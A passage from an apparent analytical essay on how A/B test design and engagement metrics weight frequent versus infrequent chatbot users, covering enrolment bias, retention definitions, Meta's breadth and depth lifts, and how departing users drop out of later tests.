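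In the example where everyone sends one more message per active day, a 14-day test gives an estimate of 0.2582 and a 13-day test gives 0.2666. The corrected estimate is 14 × 0.2582 − 13 × 0.2666, or 0.149, close to the true effect of 0.153. After a seven-day test, the same calculation gives 0.176, which is much better than 0.36 but still 15% too high. The correction is approximate because the error is not exactly proportional to 1/*k*.

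Dropping a single day would make the result depend heavily on whatever happened that day. Wang and colleagues therefore leave out each day in turn and use the average of the resulting estimates for the shorter test. Unlike reweighting people by their probability of enrolment, this method doesn't require the company to know how often each person visits.

They tried the correction on two sets of simulated tests. Each test lasted 14 days with 1,000 people per arm, and each person's daily chance of visiting was a random number between 0 and 1. Frequent users gained more from the new version on each active day, and the true effect was 1/3. In the second set, they added a novelty effect, an extra boost that wore off as a person used the product more. The table shows the average error over 100 simulated tests of each kind.

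| Estimate | Without novelty effect | With novelty effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.0220 | 0.0373 |
| Corrected with the jackknife | −0.0022 | 0.0132 |

Without the novelty effect, the jackknife correction reduced the error from about 7% of the true effect to a level indistinguishable from zero. With the novelty effect, it removed almost the same amount, about 0.024, and left an error of 0.0132. The remaining error probably comes from the novelty effect, which the jackknife is not designed to remove.

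The bias from over-representing frequent users is also milder in these simulations than it would be in many real products. When daily chances of visiting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 93% of people visit within 14 days, compared with 59% of the invented population. Wang and colleagues say the corrected estimates were also closer to long-term results in several real data sets, but they give no figures.

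### Updates that change how often people visit

Both the error formula and the jackknife assume that a new version does not change how often people visit. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption based on their experience that most tests at Microsoft did not noticeably change visit frequency. They advise analysts to check it by comparing average active days in the two arms.

The assumption is reasonable for a small change to a search page, but it fails when a company tests a chatbot update meant to make people come back more often and the update works. In a three-week test of a deployed chatbot with about 6,700 users per arm, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that the share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned within seven days rose by 2.60 points,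 while total active minutes per user did not change significantly. IceBreaker's metrics include the number of days per week a person is active. If OpenAI's employees are right that HH, the version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew, made people more likely to come back daily, OpenAI's test also violated the assumption.

The error can run in the opposite direction when a new version changes how often people visit. Suppose it leads monthly users to visit twice as often after their first day with it, and changes nothing for anyone else. Once all 600 monthly users had tried it, they would make about 140 extra visits a week. In a seven-day test, most of them never see the new version, and those who do have only a few days left to return. The test would record about 13 extra visits, or 0.03 for each of the 425 people enrolled, when the true figure is 0.14 per person.

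Changes in frequent users' habits show up much faster. If someone who comes five days a week starts coming six days a week after their first day with the new version, a seven-day test records about 80% of the gain, compared with less than 10% for the monthly users. A short test of return rates can therefore favour a version that brings frequent users back slightly more often over one that brings rare users back much more often. The jackknife cannot correct this, because enrolment is no longer the only reason the estimate changes with the length of the test.

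### Open and fixed observation windows

People also join a test on different days, so in a 14-day test, someone who first appears on day 1 can supply 14 days of data and someone who first appears on day 14 only one. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of handling this at Microsoft. With an open window, analysts use all the data from everyone who appears. With a fixed window, they follow each person for the same number of days, typically seven, and exclude anyone who arrives too late to complete them.

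A fixed window measures everyone for the same length of time but makes the over-representation of frequent users worse. In a 14-day test with a seven-day window, only people who appear in the first week count. For the invented population, this reduces the sample from 592 people to 425 by excluding 67 weekly users and 100 monthly users, which raises the daily users' share from 17% to 24%.

Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues recommend the open window for most tests, mainly because it includes more people and so detects small effects more reliably. They studied metrics from the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, averaged first over each person's active days and then over people. In one simulation on Edge data, they added an effect of 1% on weekdays and 11% at weekends. The open window gave an estimate of 3.85% and the fixed window 3.65%, compared with a long-term figure of 3.8%. The difference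 was not statistically significant, and in their experience the choice of window did not change launch decisions.

Their result doesn't settle the question for products with many rare users. In their mathematical model of an online service such as Bing, they assume that every user has the same chance of visiting each day and that the new version does not change how many days people are active. They leave differences between heavy and light users to later research.

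Analysts cannot calculate seven-day retention for someone who first appeared on day 10 of a 14-day test, because that person will not have had seven days to return when the test ends. The company can exclude late arrivals, who are mostly light users, or stop enrolling people after 14 days and keep tracking those already enrolled for another seven. The second option would keep all 592 people in the sample, but the test would take three weeks.

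## Choosing a metric: how much each person counts

The metric determines how much each person enrolled in a test counts. Two analysts with the same records can recommend opposite versions if one adds up messages and the other counts the people who came back.

To isolate the effect of the metric, suppose each arm contains 1,000 people in the same mix as the invented population, all of whom have already tried their arm's version. The analysts measure one week and count all 1,000, including people who don't open the chatbot that week. In the control arm, the 100 daily users have 630 active days in total and send 12,600 messages. The 300 weekly users have 300 active days and send 1,500 messages. The 600 monthly users have 140 active days and send 420 messages.

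The daily users are therefore 10% of the people, but they account for 59% of the active days and 87% of the messages. Their share of messages is higher because they are active on more days and also write more on each of those days. Hicke and Tomlinson similarly found that Copilot users who were active on more days held more conversations per day.

### Six common metrics

The simplest metric is total messages, which weights people by how much they write. Messages per enrolled person weights them the same way, though it sounds more equal. It divides each arm's total by the number of people in it, and random assignment makes that number about the same in both arms, so the percentage change and each group's weight in it stay the same.

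The share of days active weights people more evenly. Analysts calculate the fraction of days in the week that each person used the product, then average over people. Someone who sends 200 messages on a Monday adds no more than someone who sends one. A week has only seven days, so a heavy user counts at most seven times as much as someone who comes once. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026), which tested a system that suggests opening messages to users, measures retention by their active days.

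Messages per active user divides the total number of messages by the number of people who used the product during the week. Unlike the number of people in the arm, this denominator can change with the version. If light users stop coming, the denominator falls proportionally more than the total, so the average rises.

When the metric is the share of all ratings that are positive, each person's weight is the number of ratings they give. If everyone rates the same fraction of their messages, the weights match those for total messages. If that fraction varies, the people who give the most ratings still count most, but they may not be the heaviest users.

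The share of people who return at least once comes closest to one person, one vote, because further visits after the first return don't count. The table shows each group's usage weight, which is the share of a metric's value in the control arm that comes from that group.

| Metric | 100 daily users | 300 weekly users | 600 monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Messages per enrolled person | 87% | 10% | 3% |
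| Messages per active user | 87%, but the number of active users can also change | 10% | 3% |
| Share of all ratings that are positive | 87%, if everyone rates the same fraction of messages | 10% | 3% |
| Share of days active | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| Share of people who return at least once | 24% | 47% | 30% |

Even in the last row, the daily users have 24% of the weight, the same as their share of the sample in a seven-day test. But almost all of them already return, so any gain has to come from the weekly and monthly users.

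### An update that 900 people use less

Now suppose the treatment arm gets an update that raises the daily users' messages by 5%, lowers the weekly users' by 5% and lowers the monthly users' by 20%. The daily users send 630 more messages in the week, the weekly users 75 fewer and the monthly users 84 fewer. The total rises by 471, or 3.2%, although 900 of the 1,000 people use the product less. If we average each person's percentage change instead, the result is a 13% fall.

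The other metrics depend on how people changed their use. Suppose they write as much as before on each active day but come on more or fewer days.

| Metric | Control arm | Treatment arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages | 14,520 | 14,991 | +3.2% |
| Messages per active user | 34.2 | 37.9 | +10.9% |
| Share of days active | 15.3% | 15.1% | −1.1% |
| Share of people who return at least once | 42.5% | 39.5% | −6.9% |

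A company would launch the update if it judged by messages, but not if it judged by active days or returning people. The largest gain is in messages per active user, and much of that gain comes from 29 people dropping out of the denominator. If people had instead come on the same days and written more or fewer messages each time, the message counts would have changed, but active days and returning people would not.

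The monthly users barely affect total messages. If all 600 of them stopped using the chatbot, the total would still be 0.9% higher than in the control arm, and messages per active user would be 47% higher.

A small overall change can also hide larger changes in opposite directions. *Bridging Passive and Active* reports that its new system raised active days by 0.04%, which it calls highly significant for a mature product with a massive user base. With the weights in the table, active days would rise by that much if everyone came on 0.04% more days, or if daily users came on 1% more days and everyone else came on 1.3% fewer. The overall figure is the same in both cases, so a company has to compare groups to find out which has happened.

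### Who gives the ratings

The share of positive ratings can also change because the mix of people writing changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that on both versions, daily users approve of 80% of the answers they rate and everyone else approves of 60%, and people rate one message in a hundred. In the control arm, 77.4% of ratings are positive. In the treatment arm, the less satisfied groups write less and so rate less, which raises the figure to 77.7%.

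Averaging each person's ratings first, then averaging across people, would remove the extra weight of people who rate often. But a person with a single rating scores either 0% or 100%, which makes the average noisier, and people who never rate still have no weight.

Some companies and researchers randomise conversations instead of people. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared designs of AI agents for software work by assigning each new conversation a design at random. The tests ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per design, on a scale from 1 to 5. One person could rate several conversations and both designs. When people rate both, differences in how generously they rate matter less, but those who rate more conversations still count more. If five people rated 15 conversations each on one design, they would supply half of its 150 ratings. These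 tests also can't show which design brought a person back, because someone who returns the next week may have used both.

### What counts as coming back

Companies use the term "day-7 retention" for two different metrics. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a chatbot that answers questions about sports data, counts people who return exactly seven days after their first day in the data. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, which tested an update to Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, Ash, counts people who return at any point within seven days.

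Whether retention means returning within seven days or on exactly the seventh day changes whose return counts. If each of the 425 people who would appear in a seven-day test of the invented population were followed for a further week, about 100 daily users, 131 weekly users and 27 monthly users would return within those seven days. Daily users would make up 39% of those counted as retained. On the seventh day itself, about 90 daily users, 28 weekly users and 4 monthly users would return, raising the daily users' share to 73%. These figures assume that people choose their days at random. A person who uses the chatbot every Tuesday will always return on the seventh day, so the stricter definition favours people with a fixed weekly routine as well as daily users.

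*Sports Agent* also shows how differently engagement metrics can change for one product. Between July and October 2026, after its developers had changed the system, questions per user rose to 1.36 times their earlier level, the share of users active on at least three days rose to 2.27 times, and seventh-day retention rose to 2.39 times. The developers compared two separate months and did not randomise, so a busier sporting calendar or a different mix of users could account for some of the rise. They also withheld the absolute values, which matter because a rise in retention from 2% to 4.8% is a smaller achievement than one from 20% to 48%.

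In the Ash test, which did randomise, the share of people who returned within three days rose by 3.12 percentage points, the largest of its four gains in retention. Active minutes per person fell by 3.0%, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 8.5% to a rise of about 2.5%. Sessions became 19% shorter. The return rate counts each person once, while total minutes count a person who talks for five hours 60 times as much as one who talks for five minutes. The results could mean that the tested version brought everyone back slightly more often for shorter talks, or that it attracted light users and lost some time from heavy ones. Slingshot has not published results by group.

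Its researchers did guard against unequal weights when they measured what people said in conversation. Users averaged more than eight sessions each, and long sessions would have dominated the rates, so the researchers used only the first 50 messages of one session per person. They did this to keep the statistics sound, but it also made each person count more equally.

### Heavy by days and heavy by volume

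The people with the most influence under one metric may have little under another, because metrics weight different things. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) studied 2,635 users of an AI tool for searching patients' medical records. It classed the fifth who completed the most tasks per active day, 527 people, as power users. They completed 59% of all tasks, with a median of five per active day, compared with two for everyone else.

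Those power users did not necessarily use the tool on most days. Their median was only seven active days, compared with three for the others, and 64 of them used it on just one day. If a test counted tasks, a clinician who tried the tool intensively for one afternoon could outweigh a colleague who ran one search on each of five days, but if it counted active days, the colleague would have five times the clinician's weight.

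The weighting also affects what a company concludes people want. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analysed about 573,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting their chats be published. People asked for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, in 34% of the conversations. When they kept only one conversation per user, the figure dropped to 7.1%. More than 80% of the fiction conversations came from 2% of the people who asked for fiction.

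An update that improved storytelling could therefore affect a third of the votes in a test that counted conversations, but about one in fourteen in a test that counted people. Use of most products is probably less concentrated. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents power users compared with Copilot, and the fiction researchers had to use internet addresses and similar prompts to guess which conversations came from the same person. Even with these problems, counting conversations gives heavy users more weight than counting people does.

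### Meta's breadth and depth

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, gives the engagement metric formulas and test results for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta launched the characters publicly in July 2024 and tested eight more versions of the underlying model over the following nine months. Each A/B test ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm, and compared the new version with the one in use.

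Meta judges a version mainly by two metrics. Engagement breadth is

breadth = average over everyone in the arm of (days on which the person engaged ÷ days in the test)

and engagement depth is

depth = total activity in the arm ÷ number of people with any activity

Meta measures a person's activity by the total number of messages they send, according to its statistical appendix. For both metrics, it reports the lift, the percentage by which the treatment arm's figure exceeds the control arm's.

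Breadth is the same metric as the share of days active. Despite its name, it counts person-days rather than the number of people a product reaches, so 100 people who come every day for a week produce the same breadth as 700 people who each come once. In the invented population, the daily users would supply 59% of it. Depth is messages per active user, so people who did not engage at all are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

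The table gives the lifts for the eight versions, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) in brackets.

| Version | Lift in breadth | Lift in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% (−1.70 to 0.95) | 3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| V9 | 1.73% (0.71 to 2.76) | 1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | 2.09% (0.94 to 3.25) | 3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| V11 | 4.47% (3.47 to 5.48) | 18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
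| V12 | 0.05% (−0.40 to 0.48) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 2.12% (1.56 to 2.68) | 19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| V14 | 8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | 0.41% (−0.12 to 0.94) | 5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

In its summary, Meta reports that seven of the eight models showed a positive lift, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth (V14) and 19.4% in depth (V13). That count is correct for each metric separately, but V8 did not rise in breadth and V12 did not rise in depth, so six models rose on both. Four rose on both by a statistically significant amount.

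Depth usually moved much more than breadth. With V13, people who engaged sent 19.4% more messages on average, while person-days rose by only 2.1%. If the number of people who engaged stayed about the same, most of that gain came from more messages per active day, which gives the most weight to people who already write a lot. The two lifts aren't enough to tell whether that number held steady, because depth also rises when the least active users leave. Meta's figures also don't show which users wrote more. Conversations may have grown longer because users liked the characters, but Meta was also training its models partly on signs that users would keep chatting, so the gains are harder to interpret.

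### How depth can rise when people leave

A company can raise depth by losing its least active users. Suppose the control arm has 500 active users in a week. 400 of them send 12 messages each over three days, and the other 100 send two messages each on a single day. In the treatment arm, the 400 behave the same way, but the new version causes the other 100 to leave before the measurement window opens.

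| | Control arm | Treatment arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 500 | 400 | −20% |
| Messages | 5,000 | 4,800 | −4% |
| Person-days | 1,300 | 1,200 | −8% |
| Messages per active user (depth) | 10 | 12 | +20% |

Depth rises by 20%, even though no one in the treatment arm sends more messages than their counterpart in the control arm. Breadth falls by about 8% if the analysts still count the 100 as part of the arm. If they count only the people who were active during the window, the average rises from 2.6 active days to 3, so breadth also rises, by 15%.

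The same arithmetic lowers depth when a version wins back infrequent users. If the arms were swapped, so that the new version kept 100 people whom the old one had driven away, depth would fall by 17%. V12's lower depth could in principle reflect an influx of light users, although Meta attributes the result to a fault in training.

Reporting both metrics exposes part of the problem. A manager who sees depth rise by 20% while breadth falls by 8% has good reason to ask who stopped coming, though none of Meta's eight results shows this pattern. But the two metrics can still hide a loss of users. If one in four of the remaining 400 people came on one extra day without writing more, they would replace the 100 lost person-days. Breadth would be unchanged and depth would still be up by 20%, even though a fifth of the users had left.

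This is possible because breadth and depth combine three quantities: how many people engage, how many days each of them comes, and how many messages each of them sends. Two figures cannot determine all three. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend that teams always report the numerator and denominator of a ratio as separate metrics. For depth, these are total messages and the number of active users, which would fall by 4% and 20% in the example.

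### Why a few people supply most of the noise

Extreme users also make a test's result less certain. Suppose a company randomly splits the 1,000 people into two arms of 500 and gives both the same version. On average, each arm gets 50 daily users, but chance might put 53 in one and 47 in the other. Each daily user sends about 126 messages a week, and everyone else sends about two, so the arm with 53 will send nearly 11% more messages. A split at least this uneven would happen about six times in ten. The update in the earlier example had a real effect of only 3.2%.

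The noise in an average depends on the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, so the people furthest from the mean contribute most. The mean in the invented population is 14.5 messages a week. A monthly user is typically about 14 messages below it and a daily user about 111 above it, so the daily user adds roughly 60 times as much to the variance. Daily users are a tenth of the people but account for about 90% of the variance. To detect the 3.2% gain in four tests out of five, the company would need about 100,000 people in each arm.

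Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, studied two weeks of spending by ten million eBay customers. Of those who bought anything, 89% spent less than $200, while the top 1% spent between $1,250 and a couple of hundred thousand dollars each and supplied 28% of the total. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulated tests in which both arms, of two million people each, got the same treatment. The difference in average spending varied so much by chance that a real test of that size could reliably detect only changes of about 7.5% or more. Most of eBay's changes have smaller effects, and its product teams considered this threshold impractical.

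Message counts are lopsided in a similar way to spending, and Meta's results show the effect. In all eight tests, the confidence interval for depth was about 1.7 to 6 times as wide as the one for breadth. A person can add at most seven days to breadth, while depth has no such limit. In V9's test, breadth rose by a statistically significant 1.73%, but the 1.4% rise in depth was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

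Companies have a statistical reason, apart from fairness, to prefer metrics that count people more equally. Dmitriev and colleagues favour calculating a ratio for each person and then averaging across people, partly because the result is usually more sensitive to small changes and less affected by extreme users. Many companies also cap or remove extreme values.

Filtering out bots can also remove real heavy users, as happened in an MSN test described by Dmitriev and colleagues. The team increased the number of slides in the picture show at the top of the home page from 12 to 16 and expected engagement to rise. Instead, measured engagement fell significantly, and the treatment arm had fewer users than it should have had. The extra slides had made some people so active that the software classed them as bots and excluded them from the analysis. After the team adjusted the filter, the arms matched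 again and the same test showed a large gain.

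## Counting people who leave

MSN's team could put its most active users back into the analysis because the site's logs still held their clicks. A company cannot do this for people who have stopped using its chatbot, because they no longer produce data. These people, and others who never used the chatbot, can drop out of the count in four ways.

### Four ways to be missing

People who left before the test began don't visit while it runs, so they never enrol, however long it lasts. If the last update drove them away, the next test measures only the people who tolerated that update.

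People who leave during the test are enrolled in it, but a metric defined on active users, such as Meta's engagement depth, excludes them once they are inactive. Analysts can often prevent this by keeping everyone in the arm and recording a zero for those who did nothing, such as zero messages sent. *How to Measure Your App* (2020), which uses Snapchat as its example, explains that this works for most engagement metrics but not for performance metrics. Someone who never opens the camera has no camera delay, and recording a delay of zero seconds would make the app look faster than it is. Ratings have the same problem, because someone who left has not given anything a score of zero.

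People who visit rarely may leave without anyone being able to tell before the test ends, because they would often have been absent anyway.

Finally, some people never joined because of what the product is like. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Misadventures in experiments for growth* illustrates this with an invented online music shop. About 80% of the songs it sells are electronic dance music, a genre that makes up 4% of the wider market. The shop tests a design that shows each song's tempo before the artist's name, and the share of page views that end in a sale rises from 4% to 6%. The share rises to 7.1% among dance fans but falls to 1.5% among other customers. If everyone in the market reacted like the customers who share their tastes, about 1.7% of page views would end in a sale with the new design, compared with 4% with the old one. The shop can make this estimate because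 some of its customers aren't dance fans, but a product that has never attracted a certain type of person has no data on how that person would react.

### Gone, or not yet due back

A company with a free chatbot has to infer churn from inactivity because, without a contract, a firm observes "only an absence of behavior" (Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie, 2018). Fader et al. (2010) point out in *Customer-Base Analysis in a Discrete-Time Noncontractual Setting* that such firms struggle to tell customers who have left from customers in a long gap between purchases.

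An absence is stronger evidence that someone has left if they used to visit often. The table shows the chance that someone in the invented population who has not left would go a given time without visiting.

| | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily user | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Weekly user | 34% | 1% | almost 0 |
| Monthly user | 79% | 36% | 5% |

Suppose an update drives away one in five monthly users as soon as they try it. An analyst who knew this would give each monthly user who tried it a 20% chance of having left. After a week without a visit, that chance rises only to 24%, because most of those who stayed wouldn't have visited either. It reaches 84% after about 90 days without a visit.

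Looking at the group as a whole helps only a little. In a seven-day test on the 1,000 people, 127 monthly users try the new version and about 25 of them leave. But only 12 or 13 of the 127 would have returned before the test ended even with the old version, so the analysts find just two or three fewer people returning. The other 473 monthly users get the new version after the launch, and about 95 of them leave. In total, the company loses about 120 monthly users, while the test reveals a drop of only two or three.

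A very large test could detect this small effect, which lowers the number of people who come back during the week by about 1.3%. But if the update also led 3% more weekly users to come back, the overall figure would not change. A daily return rate, the metric that OpenAI's employees described, would be even less sensitive, because a satisfied monthly user has only a 3% chance of coming back the next day.

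Marketing researchers estimate whether customers have left with "buy 'til you die" models, such as those in *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (2026). These models compare the time since a customer's last purchase with how often that customer used to buy, so they need a history for each person. A one-week test doesn't supply that history, although a company's older logs might. Even with it, Ulrich (2026) advises in *Dead Reckoning* that firms report the probability that customers will return by a stated date and give any total of remaining customers as a range.

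A longer test would reveal more departures but risks survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who remain. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists this bias among the hazards of long tests. If one version drives more people away, the people still active in the two arms after three months are no longer comparable. The paper also describes how worse search results make people search more at first and abandon the search engine later. A short test would record the extra searches and miss the departures.

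### Who stays in the denominator

Whether a retention rate reflects departures depends on who is in the denominator. One approach is to follow a fixed group of new users. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* grouped clinicians by the month in which they first used the tool. To calculate retention three months later, the researchers counted how many of the group used the tool in that month, even if they had skipped the months between, and divided by everyone who had started, including anyone who left after a day.

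Retention can also be measured only among people who are using the product now. Duolingo, the language-learning app, calls someone a current user if they are active today and were active in the past week, and tracks the share of current users who return the next day. Someone who left last month is no longer in the denominator. In 2018, when growth in daily active users had stalled, the company simulated a steady 2% monthly improvement in each of its rates and found that raising this one would help most. It then set up a team to run A/B tests aimed at raising that rate.

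The two approaches can rank versions in opposite orders. Suppose each arm receives 1,000 new users, of whom 400 are keen and 600 are casual. In the control arm, 95% of keen users and 50% of casual users come back each week, and those who miss a week never return. The new version changes nothing for keen users, but only 20% of casual users come back each week.

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
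| Active in week 2 | 680 | 500 |
| Active in week 3 | 511 | 385 |
| Share of week 2's users who came back in week 3 | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Share of the original 1,000 active in week 3 | 51.1% | 38.5% |

The new version has higher retention among current users because it has already driven away most of the people who were likely to leave. In the fixed group, its retention is more than 12 points lower.

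Tracking a fixed group of users still undercounts rare visitors. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted a new user of Meta's AI assistant as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Someone who uses the assistant about once a month and has no intention of leaving has only a 21% chance of being active in that window. If a version drove away a fifth of these monthly users, their measured retention would fall from 21% to 17%, a drop of four percentage points, although the true loss would be twenty.

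### Five launches in a row

Companies update chatbots repeatedly, and each test enrols only the people whom earlier updates have not driven away. The update in the previous section raised daily users' messages by 5%, but lowered weekly users' by 5% and monthly users' by 20%. Suppose a company launches five updates with these effects, and each 20% fall comes from a fifth of the remaining monthly users leaving. Weekly users stay but write less. The last column shows the gain in total messages that a test would find if it covered everyone remaining.

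| Launches so far | Monthly users | All users | Messages per week | Gain found by the latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 14,520 | |
| 1 | 480 | 880 | 14,991 | +3.2% |
| 2 | 384 | 784 | 15,514 | +3.5% |
| 3 | 307 | 707 | 16,087 | +3.7% |
| 4 | 246 | 646 | 16,709 | +3.9% |
| 5 | 197 | 597 | 17,379 | +4.0% |

Messages have risen by 20%, and 403 of the 1,000 people have left. Each test also shows a larger gain than the last, although every update affects each group in the same way. The gains grow because fewer of the people who would have reduced them remain. Even the average of each person's percentage change, which counts everyone equally, improves from a 13% fall at the first launch to a 9% fall at the fifth.

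Messages per person double, from 14.5 to 29.1 a week, but daily users write only 28% more than at the start. An executive who saw the average double might wrongly conclude that people had come to like the product much more.

As in the previous section, a company that judged updates by the share of people who return at least once in a week might not have launched even the first one. The five-launch example assumes that the remaining monthly users are as likely to leave at the fifth launch as at the first. The people who minded the updates most would probably leave first, so later launches would drive away fewer people.

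Some people who leave may later return. *State of AI* (2026) tracks groups of users on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Several groups that started with DeepSeek models shrank and then grew again, one around its third month.

None of the five tests compares the latest version with the original, so none shows the cumulative loss. A holdout, a group that stays on the old version for months, could show it.

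New users can hide the loss in a count of daily active users. Duolingo calculates its count by adding the day's new users, current users, people returning after a gap of one to four weeks, and people returning after more than 30 days. The sum leaves out everyone who stayed away, so the company has to count dormant users separately. In the invented population, about 153 people use the chatbot on an average day. Losing 403 monthly users lowers this by only 13, because each of them came on one day in thirty. If the company attracts 15 new daily users over the same period, the chart looks flat. New users join both arms of a test alike, so they don't distort the comparison, but they do hide the loss in the totals that a company follows from one launch to the next.

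### Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

In the five-launch example, each group's reaction is fixed in advance. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when the model itself changes in response to who is left. In their setting, a company retrains a model in rounds on data from its current users. Each group of users then changes in size according to

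next round's users = current users × *ν*(*R*) + *b*

Here *R* is the model's average error for the group, *ν*(*R*) is the fraction of the group that stays, which falls as the error rises, and *b* is the number of new users who join. The company trains each new model to minimize the average error over all current users, so larger groups have more influence.

Their main result is a condition under which an even balance between groups cannot last. Suppose one group wants the answer −1, the other wants +1, and the error is the squared distance between the model's answer and the one the user wants. When the groups are the same size, the answer with the lowest average error is 0, and everyone has an error of 1. If chance raises the second group to 55% of users, the best answer moves to 0.1, which lowers the second group's error to 0.81 and raises the first group's to 1.21. Suppose also that the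 fraction of a group that stays is *e* to the power −*R*, as in one of the researchers' examples, where *R* is the group's error. The larger group then keeps 44% of its users and the smaller keeps 30%. Even if equal numbers of new people join both groups, the larger group's share rises to 55.5% in the next round, and the imbalance keeps growing.

The balance can hold if people's decisions to stay depend less on the error, or if serving one group better harms the other less. But when the researchers simulated two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, accuracy for one group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

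A proposed alternative to the average is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst mixture of users that is plausible given the data. In practice, training ignores every example whose error is below a threshold and penalises the others by the square of the excess. People the model serves badly produce the large errors, so they gain weight even if the company doesn't know who they are. But the company must choose the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. In the simulation, this method kept accuracy at about 80%.

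Hashimoto and colleagues also tried the method on a tool that suggests the next word while someone types a tweet. They built ten versions of the tool, varying the training method and the mix of African-American English and Standard American English tweets in the training data. A thousand workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the tool. For tweets in African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

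The researchers assigned workers to a dialect, asked about their intentions, and simulated the later rounds from the answers, so they did not observe anyone leaving. They warn that the method can treat hostile or junk data as a neglected minority, because both produce large errors.

This work is about classifiers and text prediction, whereas a company that chooses between finished chatbot versions by A/B test is not minimising an average error over its users. In both cases, though, the people who remain supply the data for the next decision, and the similarity is closer if the company also trains on their ratings.

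### Later work on departures and updates

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) proves that a company's average accuracy can improve simply because badly served people leave. The paper assumes that groups grow when a model is more accurate for them than for others and shrink when it is less accurate. If the company trains a model once and never changes it, overall accuracy never falls, and eventually only the best-served group remains. Even with regular retraining, one group still tends to displace the others if data and computing power are unlimited. When data is limited and training is imperfect, however, several groups can settle into a stable balance, so early departures don't necessarily lead to more.

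*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the people who mainly played niche music stopped using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mainly played popular music. This fits the paper's mathematical model, in which a recommender learns mostly from the majority and the minority uses the service less after poor recommendations. In the model, the minority disappears once the majority's share passes a threshold, which depends on how easily the recommender can tell the groups apart. In one simulation the threshold was only 35%, so niche users disappeared even when they were half the population.

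The comparison of niche and popular listeners was not randomised, so something other than the recommendations may explain why niche listeners left. Shashidhar and colleagues also counted listeners as having left after 30 days without use, which includes someone who listens every two months.

People who leave may differ from those who stay mainly in how active they were. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political discussion on Reddit, found that active users were much more likely to remain. After the researchers accounted for activity and connections to other users, the extremity of a person's views had no significant association with staying. A platform can therefore lose light users without losing a particular opinion. For a chatbot, losing light users would also remove a particular preference only if they wanted something different from heavy users.

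### When leaving counts as a strong vote

Leaving is arguably the strongest vote a user can cast. Retention records that vote for people who come at least weekly, if the test lasts several weeks and measures the share of a fixed group who return. Their absence becomes clear before the test ends, they stay in the denominator, and each departure counts equally. A version that drives many of them away will lose unless it keeps as many others who would have left.

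A metric such as total messages counts a departure only by the messages the person used to write, so in the invented population, losing 180 monthly users lowers the total as much as losing one daily user. People may also leave before they have rated an answer or supplied much other evidence. *RAW* (2026), which measures whether people break off a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request, cites earlier research on errors in which a chatbot fails to make progress. In that research, a single such error came before about 45% of long-term abandonments.

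A departure also counts in only one test. If the first of five updates drives someone away, that person can lower the result of the first test, if the analysts notice the departure, but has no influence on the next four, while someone who stays influences all five.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that an A/B test can choose the wrong version even when it counts departures correctly. In the model, new users arrive at a constant rate, and each user's chance of leaving in a given period depends on the quality of the recommendations and the user's own tendency to drift away. In one example, an update makes recommendations much better for one group and slightly worse for another. In a one-period A/B test, the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. The number of users stays above its old level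 until the seventh period but eventually settles 3.5% below it.

The reversal happens because a small change in a loyal user's chance of leaving has a large effect on how long they stay. The update lowers the least loyal users' chance of leaving in each period from 56% to 42%, which extends their average stay from 1.8 periods to 2.4. It raises the most loyal users' chance from 6.3% to 7.4%, which cuts their average stay from 16 periods to 13.5. The improvement among the least loyal users dominates a short test, while the loss among the most loyal takes many periods to accumulate. Here the test misses departures among the most loyal users, so a short test does not always favour the people most attached to a product.

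## Training on usage signals as well as testing with them

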